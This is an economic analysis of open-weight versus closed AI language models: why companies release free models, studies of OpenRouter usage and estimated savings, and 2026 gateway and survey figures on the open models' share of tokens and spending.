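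Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model. It has no cloud business or corporate sales team to sell Muse Wonder, and Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the customers Muse Wonder would need. Meta therefore looks less likely than Amazon to gain from giving a model away, because it could lose sales and has no computing service that the free model would bring customers to.

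Meta may still save money on its own apps if outsiders make its models cheaper to run. If it spent $5 billion a year running similar models and outside engineers found a way to cut that by 3%, it would save $150 million a year. Meta has made this work easy to start by listing several free programs that can run Muse Spark Open, with versions tuned for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Its announcement gives other reasons for releasing the model, including wide access to advanced models and progress in safety research.

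### Developers with little else to sell

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models), MiniMax and Moonshot have no large chip or cloud business behind them. They mostly sell access to their models or help with installing them, so a free release can compete with their own main product.

Zhipu and MiniMax published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures below are for 2024, with Zhipu's converted from yuan.

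| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $43 million | $31 million |
| Research and development | $305 million | $189 million |
| Net loss | $411 million | $465 million |

Each company spent more than six times its revenue on research and development. MiniMax's net loss overstates the cash it used, because it includes changes in the accounting value of investors' shares. Without those and similar items, its loss was $244 million. Zhipu's growth did not quickly close the gap between its revenue and its costs. Its loss in the first half of 2025 was already 80% of its loss for all of 2024.

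Zhipu got about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from installing models on customers' own machines, a business similar to Mistral's. MiniMax got most of its revenue from consumer apps such as Talkie, where people chat with fictional characters. An app that runs on the company's own model is also a complement to that model, though a much smaller one than Alibaba's cloud.

These companies may give up fewer sales by publishing their models than their accounts suggest. Some foreign businesses would never send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so Zhipu doesn't lose a sale when they use its model through an American host. A developer short of processors, as Moonshot was in July, also can't sell to everyone who wants its model. But these companies still need money for their next training runs. For now it comes from investors, who need to believe that a popular free model will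 eventually lead to profits. DeepSeek began with another source of money, as an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund.

### How share prices moved after two Chinese releases

If complements protect a company, a strong free model from a rival should hurt a specialist developer more than a cloud company. Taboga compared share prices after the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table shows price changes from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last day.

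| Company or index | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

Free models may help to sell chips, but Nvidia's share price fell in 2025 because DeepSeek also reported unusually low costs for training and running its models, and investors feared that the world would need fewer chips. If an efficient model halves the computing needed per token, chip sales rise only if people use more than twice as many tokens. People used many more tokens in the following months. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, though nobody knows what it would have been without DeepSeek.

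K3 was not especially cheap, so it mainly added another strong competitor. Shares fell most at the companies behind its closest rivals, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. GLM-5.2 had been the leading open model, and M3 had been the only leading open model that accepted both images and video. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish models but earn most of their money from other businesses, hardly moved.

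Taboga does not treat these movements as effects of the two releases. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. This news could have made the falls larger or smaller. Taboga chose the dates with the help of market commentary and did not adjust the figures for wider market movements.

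Even a clean measurement wouldn't show that Alibaba's cloud protects its AI business. If Qwen made up 5% of Alibaba's value and lost 35% of its worth, Alibaba's shares would fall by less than 2%. A large company's share price can stay steady because its other businesses are big, whether or not they help it make money from models. Zhipu and MiniMax were also recent listings, and newly listed shares often swing widely. The comparison fits the complement argument but is weak evidence for it.

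### Whether developers will keep releasing free models

Training costs are probably the biggest threat to the supply of free models. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights it uses per token times the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token and DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion. If the training data grew in the same proportion, K3 took about eight times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's training run cost $5.6 million, so at the same price per unit of computing, K3's would have cost about $44 million, excluding research and failed experiments.

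Training costs may keep rising. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $50 million training run would cost $690 million in three years, and the extra profit needed from the complement would grow just as fast. Nvidia could easily pay that, but Zhipu would need far more revenue than it had in 2024. A developer can spend less if it accepts falling further behind, because better methods make a given level of performance cheaper over time.

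In Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that rising costs will help to separate open and closed models. He expects OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google to keep the lead because they can design the model, the harness and the serving system together. Developers of open models would eventually stop competing with them on general tests and make cheaper models for narrower jobs. A business would choose one that was good enough for its task and keep it, since switching costs money. Lambert thinks this market could become larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with the income spread across many companies.

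If Lambert is right, the insurer could keep using open models for its routine letters but might not find one for its most complicated claims. Lambert wrote early in 2026, and the releases since then don't yet show this retreat. Moonshot is still trying to compete with the best closed models, and Amazon advertised Ergo with scores on a dozen tests. But Ergo's main selling points are speed and low cost, which is closer to what Lambert expects.

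A Letter a Day argues, more optimistically, that companies will keep funding open models to protect their profits elsewhere. It says that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are doing versions of what Nvidia does. The argument is strong for companies that sell computing, since their reason to release models doesn't depend on selling them. It is less convincing for Zhipu or MiniMax, which have less to protect. Even a rich company can change its mind, as Meta did in April. It can also keep publishing models but tighten the licence or hold back its best one.

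The Chinese government may make it easier for the weaker developers to keep releasing open models. Taboga describes state-backed investment funds, public spending on computing centres, and vouchers that help companies pay for computing, data and AI services. This support lowers the cost of the model or brings in more customers. Taboga warns against assuming that subsidies explain any particular model's low price, because efficient engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices. The support also depends on the government continuing to want open releases.

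In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Businesses abroad could therefore keep using the Chinese models they have. But a developer might need permission to publish a new one, and even a short delay matters when a model can lose its lead within weeks. The draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the proposal.

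If Chinese developers published fewer open models, American sellers of chips and cloud computing would have more reason to fund some themselves, though not necessarily the best ones. Amazon needs Ergo to be good enough to keep its machines busy, but it can already sell Claude to customers who want something better.

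## Why buyers passed over cheaper open models in 2025

In the summer of 2025, a business could rent an open model that scored close to the best closed ones on public tests and cost far less. Most customers still chose closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated how much these customers could have saved. Their figures predate the 2026 rise in open-model use, but nobody has yet settled why buyers preferred closed models.

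### What customers chose on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue collected daily figures for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, including the tokens each model processed and the prices its hosts charged. They estimated that the gateway carried just under 1% of the market for renting language models. They matched the models to scores from Artificial Analysis and from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

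Open models processed 21% of the tokens on average, and between 15% and 30% in any one week. Because they cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models, they brought in 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, earned $76,000.

Open and closed models differed much less in test scores than in price. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models that customers used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. The time the best open models took to match the best closed model's GPQA score also fell, from an average of 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

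An open model that scores 90% as high as a closed one can still make many more mistakes. If the closed model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, the open one answers 72 correctly, so it makes 28 mistakes instead of 20.

The 21% share is also less certain than it looks, because other studies of OpenRouter got different results. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's own records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) and *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, collected figures from OpenRouter's public pages.

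| Study | Period | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 21% on average |
| Demirer and colleagues | January to December 2025 | 25% in January, 45% in August, 25% in December |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | about a third by late 2025 |
| Lisk | August 2025 to February 2026 | 25% over the whole period |

Demirer and colleagues also write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which contradicts their later figures. The studies may have treated free use differently, since OpenRouter offers some models at no charge. All four studies still found that closed models processed most of the tokens.

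### Comparing models with similar prices and scores

Customers might have chosen closed models simply because they scored higher. To check this, Nagle and Yue used a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured differences constant. For July 2025 they estimated

log(tokens) = a + b × log(price) + c × test scores + d × openness

where d is the difference in log use between open and closed models with the same price and scores. Their estimates of d ranged from −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which tests they included. Converted from logarithms, this means that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. If a closed model processed 100 billion tokens that month, an open model with the same price and scores would typically have processed between 12 billion and 37 billion.

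Nagle and Yue stress that this doesn't prove openness put customers off. Popular closed models may also have had better reputations or more reliable service, and the regression doesn't measure either. Openness, price and test scores together explained less than half of the variation in the logarithm of usage.

The result is also weaker in some versions of the analysis. When Nagle and Yue let the effects of price and test scores differ between open and closed models, the estimates of d stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. These versions covered between 82 and 127 models, a small sample for estimating so many separate effects.

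### Estimating the savings

In one example of what puzzled Nagle and Yue, customers used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B. Yet Qwen cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Qwen also scored higher on GPQA (75% to 67%) and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (52% to 46%).

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "dominated" if an open one costs less and scores higher on a given test. For each of 14 weeks from June to August 2025, they looked for dominated models and calculated what customers would have paid if all the work had moved to a better and cheaper open model. They repeated this with four tests. On average, 92% of the closed models were dominated, and these models processed 79% of all closed-model tokens.

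A closed model often had several possible replacements, so Nagle and Yue tried three ways of choosing one. The table shows the average results across the four tests. Before the change, the average price was $1.72 per million tokens.

| Replacement chosen | New average price | Fall in price | Rise in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | $0.58 | 66% | 19% |
| Best ratio of score to price | $0.49 | 71% | 17% |
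| Lowest price | $0.43 | 75% | 7% |

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter customers could have saved between 57% and 80% of their total spending by switching to cheaper open models, with a median estimate of 71%. Customers were spending about $182 million a year through the gateway, so the saving would have been between $104 million and $146 million a year.

Nagle and Yue estimated the saving across the whole market starting from a survey of 150 companies by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. They interpreted the survey as showing that businesses spent $3.5 billion on renting models in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Assuming exponential growth, they projected another $26.7 billion in the second half, for a total of $35.1 billion in 2025. A saving of 71% on that total is $24.8 billion.

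This figure depends heavily on the assumed growth. If spending had grown in a straight line, the 2025 total would have been $21.2 billion and the saving about $15 billion. Demirer and colleagues describe the same survey differently. They say spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are yearly rates, businesses spent only about $8 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and the saving would have been $6 billion to $7 billion.

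Nagle and Yue also made two higher estimates of the market, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, under which the saving could reach $48 billion. All their market-wide estimates assume that customers elsewhere chose models much as OpenRouter's customers did.

The simulation also leaves out the cost of switching and assumes prices would have stayed the same. If 79% of closed-model tokens had moved to open models, hosts would have had to process about four times as many tokens. They might have run short of processors and raised their prices, or closed developers might have cut theirs to keep customers.

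### Real preferences and poor information

Nagle and Yue suggest ten reasons customers may have stayed with closed models. They divide these into preferences that their data can't show and problems with information. The examples in the table apply their reasons to the insurer from the earlier sections.

| Group | Reason | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Tests miss some kinds of quality | The closed model invents fewer policy terms |
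| Preference | Switching costs | Its prompts work best with the closed model |
| Preference | Legal protection | It wants a large company to hold responsible |
| Preference | Security | It doesn't trust a foreign model or a little-known host |
| Preference | Variety of suppliers | It wants to keep using models from several companies |
| Preference | Limited role for open models | It uses them for experiments, not for customers' letters |
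| Information | Inattention | Nobody has noticed the cheaper model |
| Information | Caution about brands | A manager feels safer choosing a famous company |
| Information | Mistakes about open models | It thinks that using one will make its letters public |
| Information | Mistakes about foreign models | It thinks a Chinese model on its own server sends data to China |

An insurer that pays more for better letters or legal protection might be worse off if it moved to Qwen, even though its bill would fall. But if it wrongly believes that using an open model would make its letters public, accurate advice could save it money at little cost.

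Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason contributed. They describe the $24.8 billion as a measure of the value customers implicitly placed on everything other than price and test scores, including things customers may have misunderstood, so calling the whole amount waste is misleading.

Some of the reasons could fit in either group. Nagle and Yue count caution about brands as an information problem, but a manager may know that the cheaper model is good and still expect more blame if it fails. Better information about the model wouldn't change that manager's decision.

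### Hidden costs of the cheaper model

Switching costs alone could explain why many small customers stayed. The smaller firm in the earlier example would have saved $182 a day by moving its 100 million daily tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, counting every token at the input price. It would have needed more than two years to recover a switching cost of $150,000. The larger firm, with 2 billion tokens a day, would have recovered the same amount in 41 days. Both firms would have broken even somewhat sooner because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

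Many customers on OpenRouter were much smaller than either firm. The gateway served more than 4 million developers in November 2025, so spending of $182 million a year averaged about $45 each. A 71% saving would be worth about $32 a year to the average customer, which hardly pays for an hour of testing a new model. A customer with such a small bill could reasonably ignore a model that would be the better choice in Nagle and Yue's simulation.

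The cost of repairing bad answers could matter even more, as in the earlier example of the insurer's clerk. At the same input prices, one extra bad draft in about 390 would cancel the saving from using Qwen instead of GPT-4.1. A higher score on science questions or programming puzzles is weak evidence about such a small difference in the quality of letters.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, which trail closed models by more on private tests. So a closed model that Nagle and Yue count as dominated by an open one might still have been the better choice for a company's own work.

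### Cheaper closed models

Customers could have made some of these savings without choosing an open model. Nagle and Yue also ran their simulation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, and total spending on OpenRouter rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Open models accounted for about 4% of spending, so their users' bills would have risen by roughly 24% to 84%. A suitable closed model therefore cost these users less than twice as much as the open one, even though closed models as a group cost about eight times as much.

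Many customers who were paying for Claude or GPT-4.1 could probably have saved a lot by switching to an inexpensive closed model such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this but don't calculate how much of the $24.8 billion could have been saved this way, so the figure exaggerates what customers lost specifically by avoiding open models.

Some customers were already choosing cheap models. In late 2025, OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $0.16 for legal work, according to Demirer and colleagues. Both figures are below the average price of an open model that summer. But Google's models were the most popular in just over half of the 12 kinds of work in the study, so a customer looking for a bargain didn't necessarily choose an open model.

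### How typical OpenRouter's customers are

Nagle and Yue argue that businesses outside OpenRouter probably neglected open models even more. OpenRouter's customers mostly used closed models, even though the gateway makes switching easier and people who choose it are presumably willing to try different models.

This may be true of businesses that rent standard models, but much open-model use also happens outside OpenRouter. Lisk counted 9.9 trillion tokens a week across OpenRouter in February 2026, after months of rapid growth. Fireworks alone was processing about that many tokens a day in October 2025, mostly with the kind of customised models that Nagle and Yue left out. Many businesses also buy closed models directly from their developers, so open models' share of the whole market could have been higher or lower than 21%.

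OpenRouter's customers also used it for an unusual mix of work. Demirer and colleagues found that programming made up nearly half of recent use and role-play about 15%. The customers were disproportionately young technology companies, so their choices are a poor guide to what a hospital or an insurer would do, especially where security and legal protection matter more than price.

### What happened when new models appeared

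Changes in use after a new model is released can show whether customers are free to switch. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Llama didn't obviously change. Demirer and colleagues extended this work and found that the older Claude model lost almost as much use as the new one gained.

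Customers could therefore change models within weeks, at least when the new model came from the same company. They may have stayed with that company because they expected their old prompts to keep working or because they preferred Claude to anything else on offer, and the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious fall in the use of its rivals. Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programming, in August 2025. Both releases seem to have attracted mostly new use. But total use was growing so fast that a rival could have lost some customers to the new model and replaced them with others, with no visible fall in its use.

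Fradkin also found a case in which customers passed over a cheaper closed model. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a programming test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Users of two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, still used Claude more. Gemini was only a few weeks old and had usage limits at first, so some users may have switched later. But a dislike of open models can't explain their preference for Claude, because both models were closed.

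### How strongly open and closed models compete

Lisk estimated how far customers treated open and closed models as substitutes between August 2025 and February 2026. Individual models rarely changed price, so Lisk grouped each company's models into categories such as "flagship" and "value" and studied changes in each group's average price. If one group's price rose by 10%, use of another group of the same type (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a group of the other type rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within each type than between them, even though customers could reach all the models through one connection.

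The exact ratio is uncertain. Lisk had to assume the size of the market beyond OpenRouter, and the results became unstable when the assumed size was much larger. Lisk's model also divides products only into open and closed. Since most open models are cheap, some of that division could be between customers who want a cheap model and customers who want an expensive one.

If the division is real, it could partly explain Nagle and Yue's regression result. OpenRouter had listed 434 open models and 217 closed ones by December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. If open models compete mainly with one another, twice as many models share a smaller group of customers, and each gets less use than a similar closed model. Lisk's result also weakens the argument that open models hold down the prices of closed models, although a large price increase might still lead customers to switch to open ones.

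Demirer and colleagues found that customers were not very sensitive to price even when hosts offered the same open model. A host that cut its price by 10% gained only about 11% more use of that model, including requests that OpenRouter automatically sent to cheaper hosts. Model quality can't explain why customers stayed with a more expensive host, because every host ran the same model. Customers may have cared about speed or privacy, or they may not have compared prices.

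### Switching costs or quality

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models were 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same overall test score. Their two explanations for the limited use of open models are similar to Nagle and Yue's. The tests may miss important differences in quality, or customers may value open models less because of real or perceived weaknesses in reputation, privacy and support.

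Prices suggest that customers pay for more than test scores. In Demirer and colleagues' regressions, test scores alone explained 10% of the variation in log prices. Adding the developer's identity to a fuller analysis raised the explained share from 46% to 59%. That identity reflects brand, but also real differences between models that the tests miss. The newsletter writer whoisnnamdi therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, that brand matters more than measured intelligence.

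Customers also changed models too often for switching costs to be the whole explanation. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. This turnover suggests that many customers could manage the technical work of switching. When they switched, they often chose another closed model.

Other evidence suggests that switching costs play a larger role. Demirer and colleagues studied businesses that rented models through Microsoft's Azure and found that just over half used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the rest used a single model for more than 90% of their work. Azure offered a limited selection, mostly from OpenAI, but its customers were probably more established companies than OpenRouter's. OpenRouter customers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet heavily after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet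 at nearly the same price. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it appears, that customers may have built their applications around the old one, or that they may have preferred it.

Switching costs can also prolong the advantage of a model that was better first. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which customers stay with the first model that can do a particular job. Suppose Claude becomes good enough for the insurer's letters in January and an open model catches up in April. By then the insurer has written its prompts and tested them with Claude. The open model's developer could lose that customer for much longer than the 13-week lag, even if its model is now just as good and far cheaper.

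Switching costs can't explain all of the gap, because much of the use was new. Lisk found that weekly use on OpenRouter tripled in six months. Some of the growth came from existing applications, but developers starting new ones had no old prompts to rewrite and could have chosen an open model from the beginning. Closed models still kept most of the growing market, so many new customers probably preferred them for other reasons.

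The evidence from OpenRouter therefore suggests that buyers passed over cheaper open models more because of real or perceived differences between models than because of the technical work of switching. It doesn't show how much better the closed models actually were. Switching costs probably mattered more for businesses without a gateway, particularly those with fine-tuned models or complicated agents.

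Comparing new and existing applications could help separate the two explanations. If buyers chose open models much more often for new applications than for older ones doing the same work, switching costs would be a likely cause. If they chose closed models equally often for both, quality or reputation would be more likely. Researchers could then give open and closed models the same real work, without revealing which was which, to find out whether customers were paying for better answers or only for a familiar name.

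## How much businesses used and spent on open models in 2026

In the last full week of November 2026, open models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Other measures of open-model use that year range from 6% of businesses to 79% of developers. Their publishers counted different things among different customers, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

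### Why the published shares differ

Suppose ten insurers each send 10 million tokens a day to a closed model that costs $3 per million. One of them also uses an open model to read and sort its old scanned documents, which takes 150 million tokens a day at $0.15 per million. Open models then process 60% of the ten firms' tokens but account for 7% of their daily spending, $22.50 out of $322.50, and 10% of the firms use one. If a survey asked each firm which model it spent the most on, all ten would name the closed one.

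The link between the share of tokens and the share of spending is

open share of spending = s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − s)

where s is open models' share of tokens and p is the price of an open token as a fraction of the price of a closed one. In June 2026 open models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. If an open token cost a tenth as much as a closed one, they would have taken 3.9% of spending, and Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) does report just under 4%. At that price, open models would need 91% of the tokens to take half the money.

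Measuring use in tokens also gives agents far more weight than people, because agents resend so much text. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from an access key that OpenRouter classifies as human. Much of that text is stored input, which costs about an eighth as much as new input. By November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, but 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

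Survey percentages for open and closed models often overlap because some respondents use both. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically compiled list of published figures, includes a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to software. In that survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

Nobody has a count for the whole market. The gateways publish the most detailed figures, but their customers probably switch models more readily than other businesses. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably serve a lot of open models through their clouds, but Lambert has not seen either company break down usage on its cloud by type of model.

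### The rise on the gateways

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, publishes a monthly index of the models its customers use through its gateway. The table combines figures from the June report, Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) and, for August, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
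|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The share reached a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research, though a single day may not be typical. On 19 October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time.

These shares are probably too low. Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when they serve their own models. This leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, as well as Kimi K3 when a customer rents it from an independent host. Vercel also values every request at the list price, so the spending shares don't reflect negotiated discounts.

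Until June most of the growth came from DeepSeek, whose cheapest model costs about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. In July customers also began to pay for more expensive open models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, accounted for over 90% of the rise in open models' share of spending. Vercel considers K3 and GLM-5.2 the first open models to do a meaningful part of the work businesses had previously given to closed ones. Use of cheap models also kept growing, and the gateway's average price per token fell by another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

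Businesses kept paying closed developers for difficult work. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that Vercel's customers used for coding, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of what they spent on it. In June Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, on back-office agents and on tools that build applications.

OpenRouter's traffic changed even more. Taboga estimates that the share of its tokens processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in the week of 19 January 2026 to 23% in the week of 20 July. The volume these models processed nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, but OpenRouter's total grew almost eightfold. The other 77% in July included closed models from smaller developers as well as open models.

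Between early January and late November, OpenRouter's customers increased their use of paid tokens 52-fold and their spending 8.4-fold, so the average price of a million tokens fell by 84%, from $0.88 to $0.14. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives OpenRouter's estimate that reuse of stored input accounts for 33% of the fall, moves to cheaper open models for 28%, and a rise in the proportion of tokens that were input for 16%. Most of the price fall therefore had other causes than moves to open models, even though these models came to dominate the gateway.

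### More established businesses

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data, and also runs a gateway to AI models. Many of its customers chose it for the data software rather than for easy access to models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of Databricks customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The figures come from Databricks' own index, which draws on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

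In July, open models' share on Vercel's gateway was about five times their share on Databricks'. By November, their share among Databricks' customers had roughly reached the June level among Vercel's. The two companies may count open models differently, so the five-month lag is approximate. The rise at Databricks is still the best evidence that the shift to open models spread beyond developers who like to try new models.

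Ramp, a spending-management company, can see which suppliers its American customers pay. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. This figure may include businesses that used the platform for closed models, but it leaves out those that downloaded an open model or rented one through a large cloud company.

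In the same month, 43.5% of all Ramp customers, including those that bought no AI, paid Anthropic, and 39.7% paid OpenAI. If about 55% of customers bought AI in July, about 3.4% of all customers paid a platform for open models, and roughly 13 times as many paid Anthropic.

Most of these firms have little to gain from switching. The median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At that rate, a firm with 100 employees spends about $19,600 a year. Even if a free model eliminated all of that spending, the firm would need more than seven years to recover the $150,000 switching cost used in the earlier examples.

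Among the 1% of firms that spend the most per employee, the median is $10,200 per employee a month. At that rate, a firm of the same size spends about $1 million a month, so a saving of 15% would cover the switching cost in a month. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A few heavy users could therefore give open models a large share of tokens even if most businesses never tried one.

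Companies that make popular open models receive little of the money spent on AI models, according to developers' accounts. DeepSeek processed a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about $71 million, or $10 million a month, according to figures that Nolan cites. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, more than 500 times as much. Businesses spent more on DeepSeek's models than its revenue shows, because other hosts also earned money by running them.

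### What buyers told surveys

Surveys of large companies found much less use of open models than the gateway data showed. Menlo Ventures estimated their share of business use at 19% in 2024, 13% in mid-2025 and 11% in late 2025. Keenable gives the sample sizes as 600, 150 and about 500 people. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if buyers believe closed models are winning. But its last figure is not far from the 7.3% Databricks measured in July 2026, so a low share among established businesses is believable. All three surveys came before the growth of 2026.

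Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported on a survey of 100 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Wang and colleagues work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which discloses that it owns part of OpenAI. More than a third of the executives preferred closed models, and this preference had grown since the firm's first survey in March 2024. Their reasons were the pace of improvement, a lack of in-house AI specialists and data security. The last reason is surprising, as Wang and colleagues also note, because many businesses choose open models for data security.

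The executives also said the total costs of using open and closed models were converging. That fits the earlier finding that a low price per token can hide the cost of engineers, idle machines and corrections. However, the survey predates the cheap open models of 2026. Its participants came from a research company's database, not a random sample, and it excluded start-ups, which Wang and colleagues say often use fine-tuned open models.

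The developer survey with the 79% figure, from Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), seems to point the other way. But Mozilla promotes open AI, and developers can try a model without their employer relying on it. Among those who used open models, 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplied by the shares of developers using each kind, these rates mean that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one, although more had tried open models.

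### Several models at once

In the survey of large companies, 81% were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. This is limited evidence of open-model use, because a company using only GPT, Claude and Gemini, none of them open, would count towards the 81%, and their suppliers were the three most common in the survey.

The gateway data are more informative because they include open models. Constellation Research, using Vercel's figures, reports that teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, those making 100,000 to 1 million used eight, and those making more than 10 million used 35. Some of the largest teams may run products that let customers choose a model, which would raise the count even if the teams did not deliberately divide work among models.

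Vercel's customers also change their mix of models often. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix and three in five changed at least a quarter. A quarter of the teams cut their average cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, and these were mostly teams that had been paying below the average. Teams that start with cheap models and teams that start with expensive ones can both end up using a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for the rest, which a count of companies that "switched" would miss.

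Businesses change models more slowly in older applications. Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, reported in *State of AI Engineering* (2026) that teams increasingly kept several models in use. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, then nearly two years old, was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined for March 2026. A team can add a new model for a new task and keep the old one where it already works.

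### Whether open models replaced closed ones

A rise in open models' share of tokens doesn't show whether customers moved old work to them or gave them new work. Suppose a firm sends 100 million tokens a day to a closed model at $3 per million, then starts using an open model at $0.15 per million. If it moves half of its tokens to the open model, its daily spending falls from $300 to $157.50. If it keeps the old work on the closed model and sends 100 million new tokens a day to the open one, its spending rises to $315. The open model's share of tokens is 50% in both cases.

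| | Before | Moves 60% of its work | Keeps its old work and adds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tokens per day | 100 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Open tokens per day | 0 | 60 million | 150 million |
| Paid for the closed model | $300 | $120 | $300 |
| Paid for the open model | $0 | $9 | $22.50 |
| Open share of tokens | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Open share of spending | 0% | 7% | 7% |

The shares in the last two columns are identical, but the seller of the closed model loses $180 a day in one case and nothing in the other. Telling the cases apart requires the amounts as well as the shares.

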